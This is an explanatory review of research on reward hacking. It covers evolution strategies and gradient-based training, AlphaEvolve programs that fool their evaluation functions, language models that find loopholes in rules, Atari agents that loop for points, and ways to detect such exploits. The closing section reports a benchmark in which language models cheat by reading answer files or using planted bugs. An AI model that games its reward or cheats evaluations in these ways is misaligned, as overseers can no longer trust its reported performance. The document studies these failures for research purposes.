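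In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that the evolution strategy caused about 40 times as much drift as GRPO but little forgetting. They trained three models on a set of school mathematics problems and tested them on five other tasks. When they counted a question as solved if any of 32 attempts was right, the average score rose slightly for all three models with the evolution strategy and fell with GRPO. GRPO usually did better when they averaged over single attempts. They also undid the smallest changes to the parameters, often more than three-quarters of them, and performance on the training task barely changed. They attribute the earlier reports of forgetting to overfitting. This is a reasonable guess, since both earlier studies trained on only 200 examples per task, but the number of iterations and the choice of tests also differed.

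Forgetting and reward exploitation are separate problems, and none of these three studies measured exploitation. A model can lose other abilities without exploiting its reward, because a random walk through directions that don't affect the reward can still damage them. Another proposed cause of exploitation, from *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), is updates that stray from a model's natural learning path into directions that raise the reward but not real performance. Evolution strategies stray much further than GRPO, but mostly in directions that raise neither. How far a model moves is therefore a poor indicator of whether it is exploiting its reward.

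### When language models write the mutations

Evolutionary search without this averaging readily exploits its rewards. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, evolves computer programs instead of network parameters. The user supplies a problem statement, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that scores each candidate. Language models then repeatedly rewrite the programs, and the system continues from promising ones.

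Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. They describe reward hacking as a frequent failure. In one case, a program defined its own list type and changed how its length was computed, so an evaluation function that checked the length would have got a false value. Other programs scored highly by returning a type of data that the function wasn't written to handle. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but these programs could exploit it through the data they passed to it.

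A language model can invent such a trick in a single rewrite because it has learned how programming languages work. Random noise in a network's parameters is very unlikely to produce anything comparable. AlphaEvolve also scores each program exactly as written, without averaging over slightly altered versions, so a program can depend on one precise line of code. It therefore lacks any protection that averaging gives an evolution strategy. Whether a method is called evolutionary is a poor guide to how it will behave on a flawed reward.

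Bäuerle and colleagues gave their users a second language model that checked each set-up for known weaknesses before the search began. It caught many common exploits, but others still emerged during long runs. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The study doesn't report how many experiments were affected. It also had no reinforcement learning comparison group, so it can't show which approach produces more exploits.

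### Comparisons on the same flawed rewards

Two 2026 studies gave evolutionary search and reinforcement learning the same flawed rewards, but in both, the evolutionary method changed a model's prompt rather than its parameters.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated sets of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations whose loopholes lawmakers or regulators later closed. They removed those fixes and asked a model for plans that would score well under the rules. A second model simulated each plan's consequences and scored it. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, they banned that exploit and continued the search. They compared a relative of GRPO with EvoPrompt, which combines and mutates prompts, and allowed both the same number of attempts.

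On the historical rules, reinforcement learning rediscovered 61% of the known loopholes and EvoPrompt 53%. Of the strategies reinforcement learning found, 91% matched a known loophole, compared with 79% for EvoPrompt. The first strategies covered 44% of the known loopholes for reinforcement learning and 43% for EvoPrompt, so reinforcement learning gained its lead by continuing to find new loopholes after it had found the easy ones.

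This is the clearest result in favour of the view that gradient-based learning exploits more. But sampling many plans from the unmodified model found 54% of the loopholes, so EvoPrompt's evolution added nothing by this measure. The advantage of reinforcement learning may come from changing the model's parameters, which an evolution strategy would also do, so the result compares training with prompting at least as much as gradients with evolution.

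Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, used GEPA, an evolutionary method in which a language model studies the results of earlier prompts and writes improved ones. One task consisted of multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and answers that followed the hint were rewarded. Both GEPA and reinforcement learning found ways to exploit the reward in this task and two others. Most of the GEPA runs used instructions that told the optimiser to look for exploits, so their success rates can't show which method is more likely to find exploits without being told to.

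The methods differed more clearly in how visible their exploits were. GEPA's prompts often described the trick in plain language, while models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. A second language model could delete the instructions for the trick from GEPA's prompts, which reduced the exploitation and improved performance on the intended task. An evolution strategy that changes network parameters lacks this advantage, because a network's 1.7 million parameters are just as hard to interpret when they are evolved as when they are trained by backpropagation.

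There seems to be no controlled comparison of how often evolution strategies and gradient-based learning exploit rewards in games. The Atari studies that set evolution strategies against DQN or A3C compared scores and didn't count exploits. Gradient-based learning also finds exploits. It produced the flying seekers in hide-and-seek, and in the boat-racing game CoastRunners a reinforcement learning agent circled to collect bonus targets instead of finishing the race.

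A fair test would give both methods the same network, game, frame cap and number of frames, with the same discounting, clipping and treatment of lives. It would also need many runs, since one of six long runs exploited the second Q\*bert bug. If that were the true rate, an experimenter would need 17 runs of a method to have a 95% chance of seeing the exploit at least once, and considerably more to show that another method finds it less often.

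## Choosing a reward that matches the intended task

Switching to another learning algorithm does not change the reward, and a game's score is only a proxy for what the benchmark's designers want. Theorists have worked out when it is safe to optimise a proxy, but hardly any scoring rule meets the conditions, so in practice designers have to choose between rewards that fail in different ways.

### Hackable and unhackable rewards

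Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy reward with a true reward, which measures what the designer actually wants. Let J̃(π) be the expected total proxy reward of a policy π, and J(π) its expected total true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J̃(π′) > J̃(π) and J(π′) < J(π)

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true value. If no such change exists, the rewards are unhackable.

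Suppose a program can play a game in only three ways, and the designer wants it to finish the level. In one version of the game, a loop earns points for the whole episode, while in the other it stops earning points after 2,000.

| Policy | Levels finished | Score, endless loop | Score, limited loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the level | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Loop for points | 0 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
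| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the endless loop, switching from finishing to looping raises the score by 7,000 points and lowers the true value from 1 to 0, so the score is hackable. With the limited loop, no switch between these policies raises the score while lowering the true value. The definition permits the score to rank looping above standing still, as it does here, even though the two are equally useless to the designer.

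The limit stops working once the program can also play unreliably. A policy that finishes in half its episodes and scores nothing in the rest has a true value of 0.5 and an average score of 1,500. Switching from this policy to the limited loop raises the score to 2,000 and lowers the true value to 0. Looping scores higher on average until the policy finishes in two-thirds of its episodes, so a search could easily settle on the loop before it finds a policy that finishes reliably.

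Skalse and colleagues proved that this nearly always happens. If policies may choose actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof uses visit counts, the expected number of times a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of each visit count times its reward, so policies of equal value lie on flat, parallel sheets in the space of visit counts. If two rewards rank policies differently, their sheets lie at different angles or their values increase in opposite directions, so some change of policy raises one value while lowering the other. The result also holds when only policies close to the best proxy score are considered.

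For a finite set of policies, however, there is an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and doesn't give every policy the same value, unless the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. The proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies tie, so the proxy it finds may differ from the true reward only in that tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added the single-line exception to correct the original theorem. With only two policies, for example, any proxy that gives them different values must either agree with the true ranking or reverse it. The same paper proves that large sets of policies also make exploitation essentially unavoidable in learned models of a game, and that the reassuring result for finite sets does not carry over to these models.

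The networks that Chrabaszcz and colleagues evolved always played their top-rated action, so they could represent only finitely many policies. An unhackable proxy therefore exists for them in principle. But the theorem doesn't show how to find one without knowing the true reward, and there is no reason to think the Atari programmers chose one by chance.

Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a reward as hackable even if no search would ever make the only harmful change of policy. A hackable reward may therefore cause no trouble in practice.

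### Comparing with ordinary play

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the idea that designers imagine typical behaviour and pick a proxy that tracks the goal under that behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues represent typical behaviour by a base policy, and define a correlated proxy as one whose rewards correlate positively with the true rewards over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true value than the base policy.

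Suppose the base policy in the three-policy game is an ordinary player who finishes half the time and never loops, and the 3,000 points arrive when the level ends. This player's points and true reward always arrive together, so they are perfectly correlated. With the endless loop, the best-scoring policy still has a true value of 0, below the player's 0.5, so it is reward hacking. With the limited loop, the best-scoring policy always finishes, and the score is no longer hackable in this sense.

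This definition seems closer to what people usually mean by reward hacking, because it concerns the policy that optimisation produces and not other pairs of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gets a similar effect by applying the definition of Skalse and colleagues to just two policies, the best one for the proxy and a reference policy. The example also shows that a perfect correlation in ordinary play guarantees little about behaviour that ordinary players never try.

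Laidlaw and colleagues derived a lower bound on the true improvement. If r is the correlation, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy, then

(J(π) − J(base))/σ ≥ (1/r) × [(J̃(π) − J̃(base))/σ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Here J and J̃ are averages per step, and χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. The bound applies only to policies that do nothing outside what the base policy sometimes does, so it doesn't cover the loop in the example. The bound suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty for a large χ².

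They tried this in a traffic simulator where the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Without a penalty, the program blocked the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could drive fast. The true reward was −2,280 for the base policy, −57,380 without the penalty, and −1,150 with it. They did not test the method on Atari games, where it would need a base policy such as a model of human play. The penalty would presumably also discourage unusual but legitimate strategies, such as the endless crouching punches in Kung Fu Master.

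### The boat that never finished the race

The circling boat in CoastRunners comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives no points for progress around the course, only for hitting targets along the way. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the race and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

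The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a while. It drove in a large circle, timed to knock them over just as they came back, which is the endless loop in the three-policy example. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average. According to OpenAI, completing the course normally could not score as high.

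The same thing happened in other games when OpenAI extended its software for training agents on console games to more than 1,000 games. OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018) reports numerous cases of what it calls reward farming and shows recordings from Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance, where the characters become trapped in endless loops that earn rewards quickly. Gym Retro's *Getting Started* recommends an example script for checking that a new game's reward function "isn't too generous". This check is useful, but a reward function can look reasonable for a long time before an agent finds a loop that exploits it.

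OpenAI suggested three remedies for CoastRunners: imitating human players, asking people to judge the agent's episodes, and training on many similar games so that the agent could infer that the goal of a race is to finish. Imitation would probably have worked, since nearly all human players try to finish. But a reward learned from human judgements is another proxy, and Skalse and colleagues cite many Atari agents that exploited learned rewards.

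### Raw or clipped points

Most designers keep the game's score and adjust how the program learns from it. DQN, for example, clips rewards, so it maximises how often it scores instead of how much. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost worth 1,600 points then counts the same as a single pellet.

In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) trained a version of DQN on 57 games with and without reward clipping. The unclipped version used Pop-Art, a method that rescales the values the network has to predict without changing its existing predictions. Without clipping, the Ms. Pac-Man agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored more. In Time Pilot, the unclipped agent quickly shot the mothership, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more points in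 the long run.

Overall, the unclipped version did at least as well in 32 of the 57 games. Clipping often works because, as *Return-based Scaling* (2021) points out, many Atari games are designed in a way that suits collecting many rewards of any size. But a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent pursued the goal better. In Time Pilot, if the intended task is to advance through the levels, the lower-scoring agent may have come closer to it.

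Training on raw scores can lead agents to chase bonuses, as happened in Alien, and it also makes gradient-based learning harder. Without clipping or Pop-Art, the typical gradient size varied by a factor of more than a million across games, so no single learning rate suited them all. Evolution strategies avoid this problem by ranking scores, so they can train on raw scores, but they may still learn to exploit any bonuses those scores include.

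### Lost lives and distant rewards

Some experimenters end a training episode when the player loses a life, even though the benchmark counts points from all lives. This would break the Krull loop, and it might have kept canonical ES from reaching the blinking pyramid in Q\*bert, since the policy in the recording got there only after losing three lives. But it would not prevent the jump with Coily, because that leaves the player with as many lives as before.

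The drawback is that the program gets less practice at recovering from mistakes. In Krull, for example, it would never practise a second attempt after missing the fortress. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ignored the number of lives in all their experiments and still got competitive Atari results, so the rule doesn't seem essential for good play.

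Discounting also changes the objective. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that with a discount factor of 0.99, only the next dozen or so seconds matter to an agent, and suggest this as one reason the unclipped Time Pilot agent scored less in the end. Discounting makes the Q\*bert glitch less attractive, but it can favor looping over finishing in a race. At 15 decisions per second, the finish line of a one-minute race is 900 decisions away, and 0.99⁹⁰⁰ is about 0.0001. A bonus of 10,000 points for finishing would therefore be worth about one point at the start, less than a single nearby target.

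Removing the discount makes learning harder because the agent has to learn from more distant rewards. Hessel and colleagues tested this on a chain of nine positions, where moving left loses a point, moving right earns small rewards, and reaching the right-hand end gives a larger one. A simple agent learned best with discount factors between 0.5 and 0.9. They then let the agent adjust its own discount during training, using the undiscounted total reward as a guide, and this worked about as well on the chain as the best fixed value. Adjusting the discount this way brings the training objective closer to the score, but it can't correct a score that rewards the wrong thing.

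### Paying for progress, speed or the finish

Designers can also add a shaping reward, a bonus for progress that gives the program something to learn from before it can complete the task. DeepMind (2020) describes the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling. In OpenAI's account, the targets were the game's own scoring system, but they had the same effect.

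Potential-based shaping does not change the best policy. The designer assigns each state a potential Φ, such as the distance in metres along the course, and a move from s to s′ earns the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, the bonuses over an episode add up to the final potential minus the initial one. A boat that advances 100 metres gains 100 points, and it loses them if it circles back to where it started.

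To use potential-based bonuses in CoastRunners, a designer would have to find the boat's position in the game's memory and map the course. These bonuses preserve the best policy for the original reward, so the lagoon loop would remain the best policy if the agent still received points for the targets. The bonuses would have to replace those points. Even then, an unsuitable potential can mislead the search, as in the maze where reward based on straight-line distance to the goal led robots into dead ends.

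A time penalty could discourage loops, but its size is hard to choose. The blinking pyramid in Q\*bert yields about 39 points per decision, so a penalty of one point per decision would barely affect it. A penalty of 40 would make the loop lose points, but finishing the first pyramid yields only 3,625 points if the player kills no enemies. To avoid a negative total, the player would have to finish in about 90 decisions, or six seconds, which is less than a third of a second per cube. Otherwise, the best policy might be to hop off the edge as fast as possible and end the game. Skiing already gives negative scores that get worse with slower runs, and Ecoffet and colleagues describe its reward structure as notoriously hard to train on.

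Rewarding only the finish matches the intended task most closely. In CoastRunners, circling in the lagoon would then earn nothing, but so would any attempt by an agent that cannot yet finish. Booth, Knox and colleagues observe that designers usually replace such sparse rewards with denser ones, which they find by trial and error. If one random network in 100,000 could complete a Q\*bert pyramid, an evolution strategy with a population of 798 would need about 125 iterations on average to produce one success. Until then, all the candidates would tie, so their ranking would contain no information.

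Ecoffet and colleagues rewarded a simulated robot arm only for placing an object on the correct shelf. PPO earned no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore solved the task, and networks trained on its solutions placed the object correctly in 99% of trials. Better exploration therefore makes rewarding only task completion more practical, but it also makes the search more likely to find any bug that triggers that reward.

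### Is an exploit a failure?

Some people would say that nothing went wrong in Q\*bert or CoastRunners, because the program had to raise the score and found a real way to do so. Human Q\*bert players also use the jump with Coily, and speedrunners are usually admired for finding glitches that save time. If the score is the goal, the proxy and the true reward are identical, so reward hacking is impossible by definition.

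Others reply that the score was only a stand-in for racing ability. OpenAI put CoastRunners in its benchmark to measure that ability, and an agent that can't finish a race doesn't demonstrate it. OpenAI also objected that such behaviour violates the basic engineering principle that systems should be reliable and predictable.

Lehman and colleagues describe a similar argument in their collection of anecdotes. William Punch worked with a group of physicists who wanted to find a new form of carbon. They used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had allowed this. Both sides had a point. The physicists corrected the model, but the search found another impossible arrangement, and they ended the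 collaboration without a new form of carbon.

The collection also shows how much the classification of a result depends on what the experimenter hoped for. When Karl Sims rewarded virtual creatures for their average speed, they evolved into tall towers that fell over. Lehman and colleagues classify this as a badly specified goal. When another team asked for a six-legged robot that walked without its feet touching the ground, the search produced one that flipped over and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues classify this as a legitimate solution. Both results satisfied the measure as written, but only the robot team was pleased with what it got.

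People who consider exploits real strategies have good reason to leave bugs in a benchmark. Old and new scores remain comparable, and anyone may use any trick the cartridge allows. For consistency, the human scores would also have to come from players who know the tricks, which would make some superhuman results look less impressive.

If the score is a stand-in for the intended task, the natural response is to patch the bug or exclude the episodes that use it. *Go-Explore* describes a bug in Montezuma's Revenge, the "treasure room curse", that lets a player stay indefinitely in a room where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. The paper praises the discovery and says that finding such bugs before a game goes on sale is commercially valuable, but its researchers removed the affected games from the training data so that the bug would not inflate their scores. Another version of the search,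 which used the level number to favor the highest level reached, spent less time on the bug without any change to the reward.

The case for excluding exploits is stronger when a benchmark is meant to measure general competence, because a million points from one glitch are weak evidence of how well a program would learn another game. However, patching an exploit may solve the problem or lead to a new exploit. In the video game NERO, evolving robots learned to wiggle up walls that they were supposed to walk around, and they behaved as intended once the developers fixed the bug. The researcher Krcah was less successful when breeding virtual creatures to jump. The first reward measured the height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures grew into tall towers instead of jumping. Krcah then measured the height of the block that had started closest to the ground, and the search produced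 creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which tipped over and swung their foot into the air.

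## Measuring and testing what an agent has learned

Fixing one reward may only expose another loophole, so researchers still have to check what a trained agent does. This includes checking how scores are calculated, because episode length and the method of averaging across games can exaggerate or hide an exploit. It also requires experiments, such as changing the game to see whether the skill carries over.

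### How a frame cap puts a number on a loop

Suppose a policy has s₀ points when it enters a score loop at step t₀, and the loop pays r points per step. If the policy never leaves the loop, a cap of T steps gives it a final score of

S = s₀ + r(T − t₀)

In a long episode, early play hardly affects the score, which grows almost in proportion to the time limit T set by the experimenter. For example, the blinking pyramid in Q\*bert would yield at most about 175,000 points under a five-minute cap and about a million under a 30-minute one.

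Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, noted that most recent papers capped play at 30 minutes, while Machado and colleagues had capped it at five. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so the longer cap multiplies its score by about six. The longer cap also erases differences between agents. Several leading programs scored almost the same in Atlantis and Video Pinball because they were all still playing when time ran out.

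Toromanoff and colleagues argued that episodes should have no cap, partly because human record holders play for hours. A fault in the emulator made this difficult, because it could make episodes hang, and a single hang could spoil a whole training run. In the tank game BattleZone, uncapped episodes regularly hung, and more than 20 hours of random actions brought neither a reward nor a game over. Yars' Revenge had the same problem less often.

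The proposed benchmark, SABER (Standardized Atari BEnchmark for general Reinforcement learning algorithms), therefore limits the time without reward instead of the total time. An episode ends at game over, after five minutes without reward, or after 100 hours. The five-minute rule also ends Tennis episodes in which the agent does not serve. Agents train and play under the same rules, with sticky actions, all 18 joystick actions and no signal when they lose a life.

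Ending a game after five minutes without a reward doesn't stop a score loop, because the loop keeps producing rewards. In 100 hours, the Q\*bert glitch would earn about 210 million points if the software counted correctly every time the score passed a million, compared with the human record of 2.4 million. An uncapped benchmark therefore makes an endless exploit look even better than a capped one does, but also easier to spot. If an agent's score at 30 minutes is six times its score at five, it has probably found a loop or learned to play without losing, and a recording of the game should show which.

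Toromanoff and colleagues recorded scores with games capped at five minutes, capped at 30 minutes and uncapped. They tested Rainbow, which combines six improvements to DQN, and Rainbow-IQN, their extension of Rainbow. Rainbow-IQN beat the human record in no games with the five-minute cap, one with the 30-minute cap and four with no cap. In Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids, it was still scoring after 100 hours.

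The agents trained by Toromanoff and colleagues also got stuck in low-scoring loops. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the level changes, and the agent collected the same one repeatedly until time ran out. The agents behaved very similarly in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. Evolved players had looped in Krull and Elevator Action five years earlier, so gradient-based learning produced loops in at least two of the same games, though not necessarily the same loops.

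As in Montezuma's Revenge, the score counter rolls over at a million in Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender, so an agent that plays almost perfectly can end with any score between zero and a million and may rank below a weaker one. To detect rollovers, Toromanoff and colleagues advise logging every reward below −1,000, because they found no genuine reward that low in any of the 61 games.

### Turning many games into one figure

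Scores in different games have different scales, so researchers usually convert them before averaging. The human-normalised score places an agent between random play and a human reference player:

normalised score = 100% × (A − R)/(H − R)

An agent's normalised score is (A − R)/(H − R), where A is the agent's average score, R is the average for random play and H is the human reference. For Q\*bert, Toromanoff and colleagues list 188.75 for random play and 13,455 for the usual human reference. The run that found the second bug averaged 263,242, so its normalised score is 263,053/13,266, or about 1,983%.

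Suppose the same algorithm is half as good as a person in seven other games, scoring 50% in each, while in the eighth it exploits a bug in the game that it triggers about a quarter of the time. Its median over the eight games is 50%, but its mean is (1,983 + 7 × 50)/8, or about 292%, which misleadingly suggests a player nearly three times as good as a person.

An agent's score also depends on the human reference used. Toromanoff and colleagues regard the usual one as a beginner's score and prefer world records. The median world record is about 4,400% on the usual scale. The exploiting run in Q\*bert scores 1,983% on that scale but 11% against the world record. Record holders have presumably used every trick they know, so this baseline also gives an agent less credit for finding one. Rainbow-IQN's median was 3.1% against world records, which makes earlier claims that agents of that time were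 superhuman look premature.

The median has weaknesses too. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that an agent could score zero in nearly half the games without changing the median. The median also varies a lot from one set of training runs to another. They recommend the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the normalised scores, pooled across all runs and games.

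With three runs per game, the eight-game example has 24 scores. The three long canonical ES runs in Q\*bert scored about 1,983%, 124% and 37%, and the other 21 scores are all 50%. The mean is now 133%. The interquartile mean is 50%, because it drops the six highest scores, including the exploit, and the six lowest, and the remaining twelve are all 50%.

Averaging only the middle half of the scores gives a fair summary of how the algorithm usually performs, but it doesn't test for exploits. It excludes the Q\*bert result because the score is extreme, and would have excluded a legitimate breakthrough of the same size. A modest exploit that scores within the middle half would count in full.

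### Why every run belongs in the table

Agarwal and colleagues also measured how much luck affects a typical comparison. They took five algorithms designed to learn 26 Atari games from 100,000 steps each, or two to three hours of play, and trained each algorithm 100 times. They then drew small samples from these runs, treating each sample as a separate study. Published medians, mostly from five to 20 runs, were well above or below the median of a typical sample, and at least one published ranking was probably reversed.

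Establishing a 25% improvement in the median took about 25 runs, and establishing a 10% improvement took 100. The interquartile mean required fewer. Since few laboratories can do so many runs, Agarwal and colleagues suggest reporting an interval with every average. A program resamples the runs of each game with replacement, recalculates the average thousands of times, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. With only three runs, this interval still tends to be too narrow.

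Some papers report the highest score reached at any point in training instead of the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older algorithm this way, it scored far higher than a newer one that had supposedly beaten it. This protocol is especially misleading when agents can exploit bugs, because it favors the checkpoint that happened to trigger a bug most often.

A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average, so it shrinks as the number of runs grows, even though the runs themselves vary as much as before. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) stress this difference in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO and another gradient-based method 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. In one task, where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, about 30% of the PPO runs failed completely, yet none of these failures fell within one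 standard deviation of the mean.

Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs and highlighting the learning curves at those percentiles and at the median. This would catch a bug that one run in six learns to exploit, as in Q\*bert, but could still miss a bug exploited in only one run out of 100. With three or five runs per game, the individual scores fit in the table, so there is no need to choose a statistic. Chrabaszcz and colleagues printed theirs, so readers can see that one Q\*bert run was unlike the others.

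### Making the game easier

No statistic can show how an agent earns its points. A more direct test is to change the game in a way that shouldn't trouble a player who has learned it. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced a tool of the same name that does this by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. The tool now offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games, and most of the variations make the game simpler.

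Testing an agent on an easier version of a game is more informative than testing it on a harder one, because a lower score on the harder version may be due to the added difficulty. An agent whose score collapses on a version that people find easier probably never had the skill that its original score suggested.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents trained on the original games for 200 million frames. The table gives interquartile mean scores for three gradient-based methods, first in the original game and then in the altered one. IMPALA learns from many games played in parallel.

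| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 / −2 | 99 / −1 | 94 / −3 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 / 0 | 31 / 8 | 33 / 35 |
| Frostbite, ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 / 198 | 301 / 9 | 281 / 0 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 / 19 | 13,525 / 0 | 6,244 / 0 |
| Pong, opponent stands still after its shot | 19 / −15 | 18 / −15 | 9 / 6 |

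To compare results across games, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play from the agent's score in each version of a game, then express the change as a percentage of the original difference. If random play scores about −20 in both versions of Pong, DQN's lead over random play falls from 39 points to five, a loss of about 87%.

About 130 people played 15 of the games for comparison. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes, then played an altered version for another 15. On the altered versions, human scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA lost over half its score in ten of the 15 games, and the other methods did worse.

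The comparison has two weaknesses. People always played the altered version last, so practice may explain part of their improvement. Blüml and colleagues also chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the ten-out-of-15 result is weak evidence of how often IMPALA would fail on a random change. But every algorithm also did worse on a broader set of about 30 variations, and human practice can't explain why trained agents' scores drop to zero.

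The failures have different causes. The Boxing variation changes only a colour, so it tests visual recognition, and the result shows that the networks recognise their own boxer by its shade. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but agents can score more by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys. Without monkeys, an agent that never learned to climb can score almost nothing, so removing them tests for reward exploitation.

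Testing an agent on one alteration per game isn't enough. In Freeway, IMPALA coped with stopped cars better than PPO did. In a second version, which HackAtari labels "stop all cars edge", PPO's score rose from 31 to 39 and IMPALA's fell from 33 to 11. A researcher who tried only one version would have misjudged one of the two agents. Blüml and colleagues also warn that agents could overfit to the variations once they become popular, so some should stay out of training.

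All these agents learned by gradient-based methods. An evolved network might do better or worse, and finding out requires running it.

### Watching the wrong paddle

The Pong result arises because the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a slight delay, and the two positions are more than 99% correlated. An agent can therefore do well by copying the other paddle, even if it mostly ignores the ball.

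Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found this using agents whose decision rules people can read. Their program lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations between them, such as distance, and then chooses an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about those relations. In Pong, the questions were about the vertical distance between the two paddles.

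To test whether ordinary neural networks also relied on the opponent's position, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. Both the networks and the readable agents fell to the level of random play. When the researchers retrained the readable agents without access to the opponent's position, the agents played well whether the opponent was visible or hidden.

An agent that copies its opponent's paddle still wins at Pong, so the copying isn't reward exploitation, but it is a reason to distrust a perfect score as evidence of skill. Several evolution strategy runs scored the maximum of 21 in 2018, and the score alone doesn't show whether they used the same shortcut.

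Importance maps, also called saliency maps, are a popular way to inspect networks. They highlight the parts of the screen that influence a network's choice. In Pong they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible, but they didn't reveal the problem because they don't show how the network uses what they highlight.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) turns such maps into numbers and then tests the conclusions drawn from them. It adds up the highlighted pixels for each object and tracks the totals during training. In Breakout, DQN and a variant called QR-DQN ended up giving about 60% of their attention to the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. Changing the bricks' colour made the performance of DQN and QR-DQN collapse, while A2C and PPO played as before. QR-DQN had scored about as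 well as A2C and PPO in the normal game, so its score there did not reveal this weakness.

Even this result may not hold in other set-ups. In the HackAtari tests, a different DQN agent scored slightly higher when all the bricks turned red, but its score fell from 123 to 4 when the paddle and ball turned red. These tests used different training settings and a different new colour, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

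In a second experiment, Beylier and colleagues built a version of Pong with an extra ball that earned nothing. Trained agents still attended to it and sometimes went to hit it when they could reach only one of the two balls. Maps can therefore suggest what to test, but the test has to measure behaviour. Beylier and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that researchers had run experiments to check only 7% of claims based on such maps.

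### Recordings and a second counter

Recordings exposed most of the exploits in Atari games, and watching them remains the easiest check. The choice of episode matters when an exploit is rare. A person who watched one of the 30 Q\*bert test episodes at random would have missed the blinking pyramid 73% of the time, and a person who watched five would have missed it 18% of the time. Watching the highest-scoring episode first would have revealed it immediately.

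In studies too large for anyone to watch every episode, software can measure progress towards the intended task separately from the score. Delfosse and colleagues measured how often agents completed the level in Kangaroo. Ordinary neural networks earned high normalised scores but never completed the level. When the researchers added a reward for getting closer to the joey, their interpretable agents completed it every time.

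In Q\*bert, a counter for completed pyramids would also have revealed the exploit, by showing that the agent scored nearly a million points while completing only one pyramid. Somebody has to find the right value in the console's memory for each game, as with the score, and the counter can also contain mistakes. But if the agent isn't trained on the counter, the search doesn't favor agents that exploit those mistakes.

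### Planting a loophole on purpose

All these checks are meant to find exploits nobody knew about. If the experimenter plants the loophole instead, software can log each use, and no one has to interpret a recording. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), Roth, Samanta and colleagues built such a test from 21 text games for language models, including Wordle, Sudoku, Battleship and several negotiation games.

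The models play through a layer of software that also lets them browse a small set of files. Some of these files offer a way to cheat. In Wordle, for instance, one contains the answer. In Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of disks without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one, the model can read the game's code and discover that the program no longer enforces this rule. The software marks an action as a hack if it opens a forbidden file or uses a planted bug.

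Each model played every game in five sessions of three consecutive games. The hack rate is the share of sessions with at least one hack. The table gives the average and range for 12 models.

| Planted loophole | Games | Average hack rate | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| File containing the solution | 13 | 12.7% | 0%, 56.3% |
| Bug in the game's code | 5 | 34.8% | 8%, 50% |
| File with the opponent's instructions | 8 | 17.5% | 0%, 60% |
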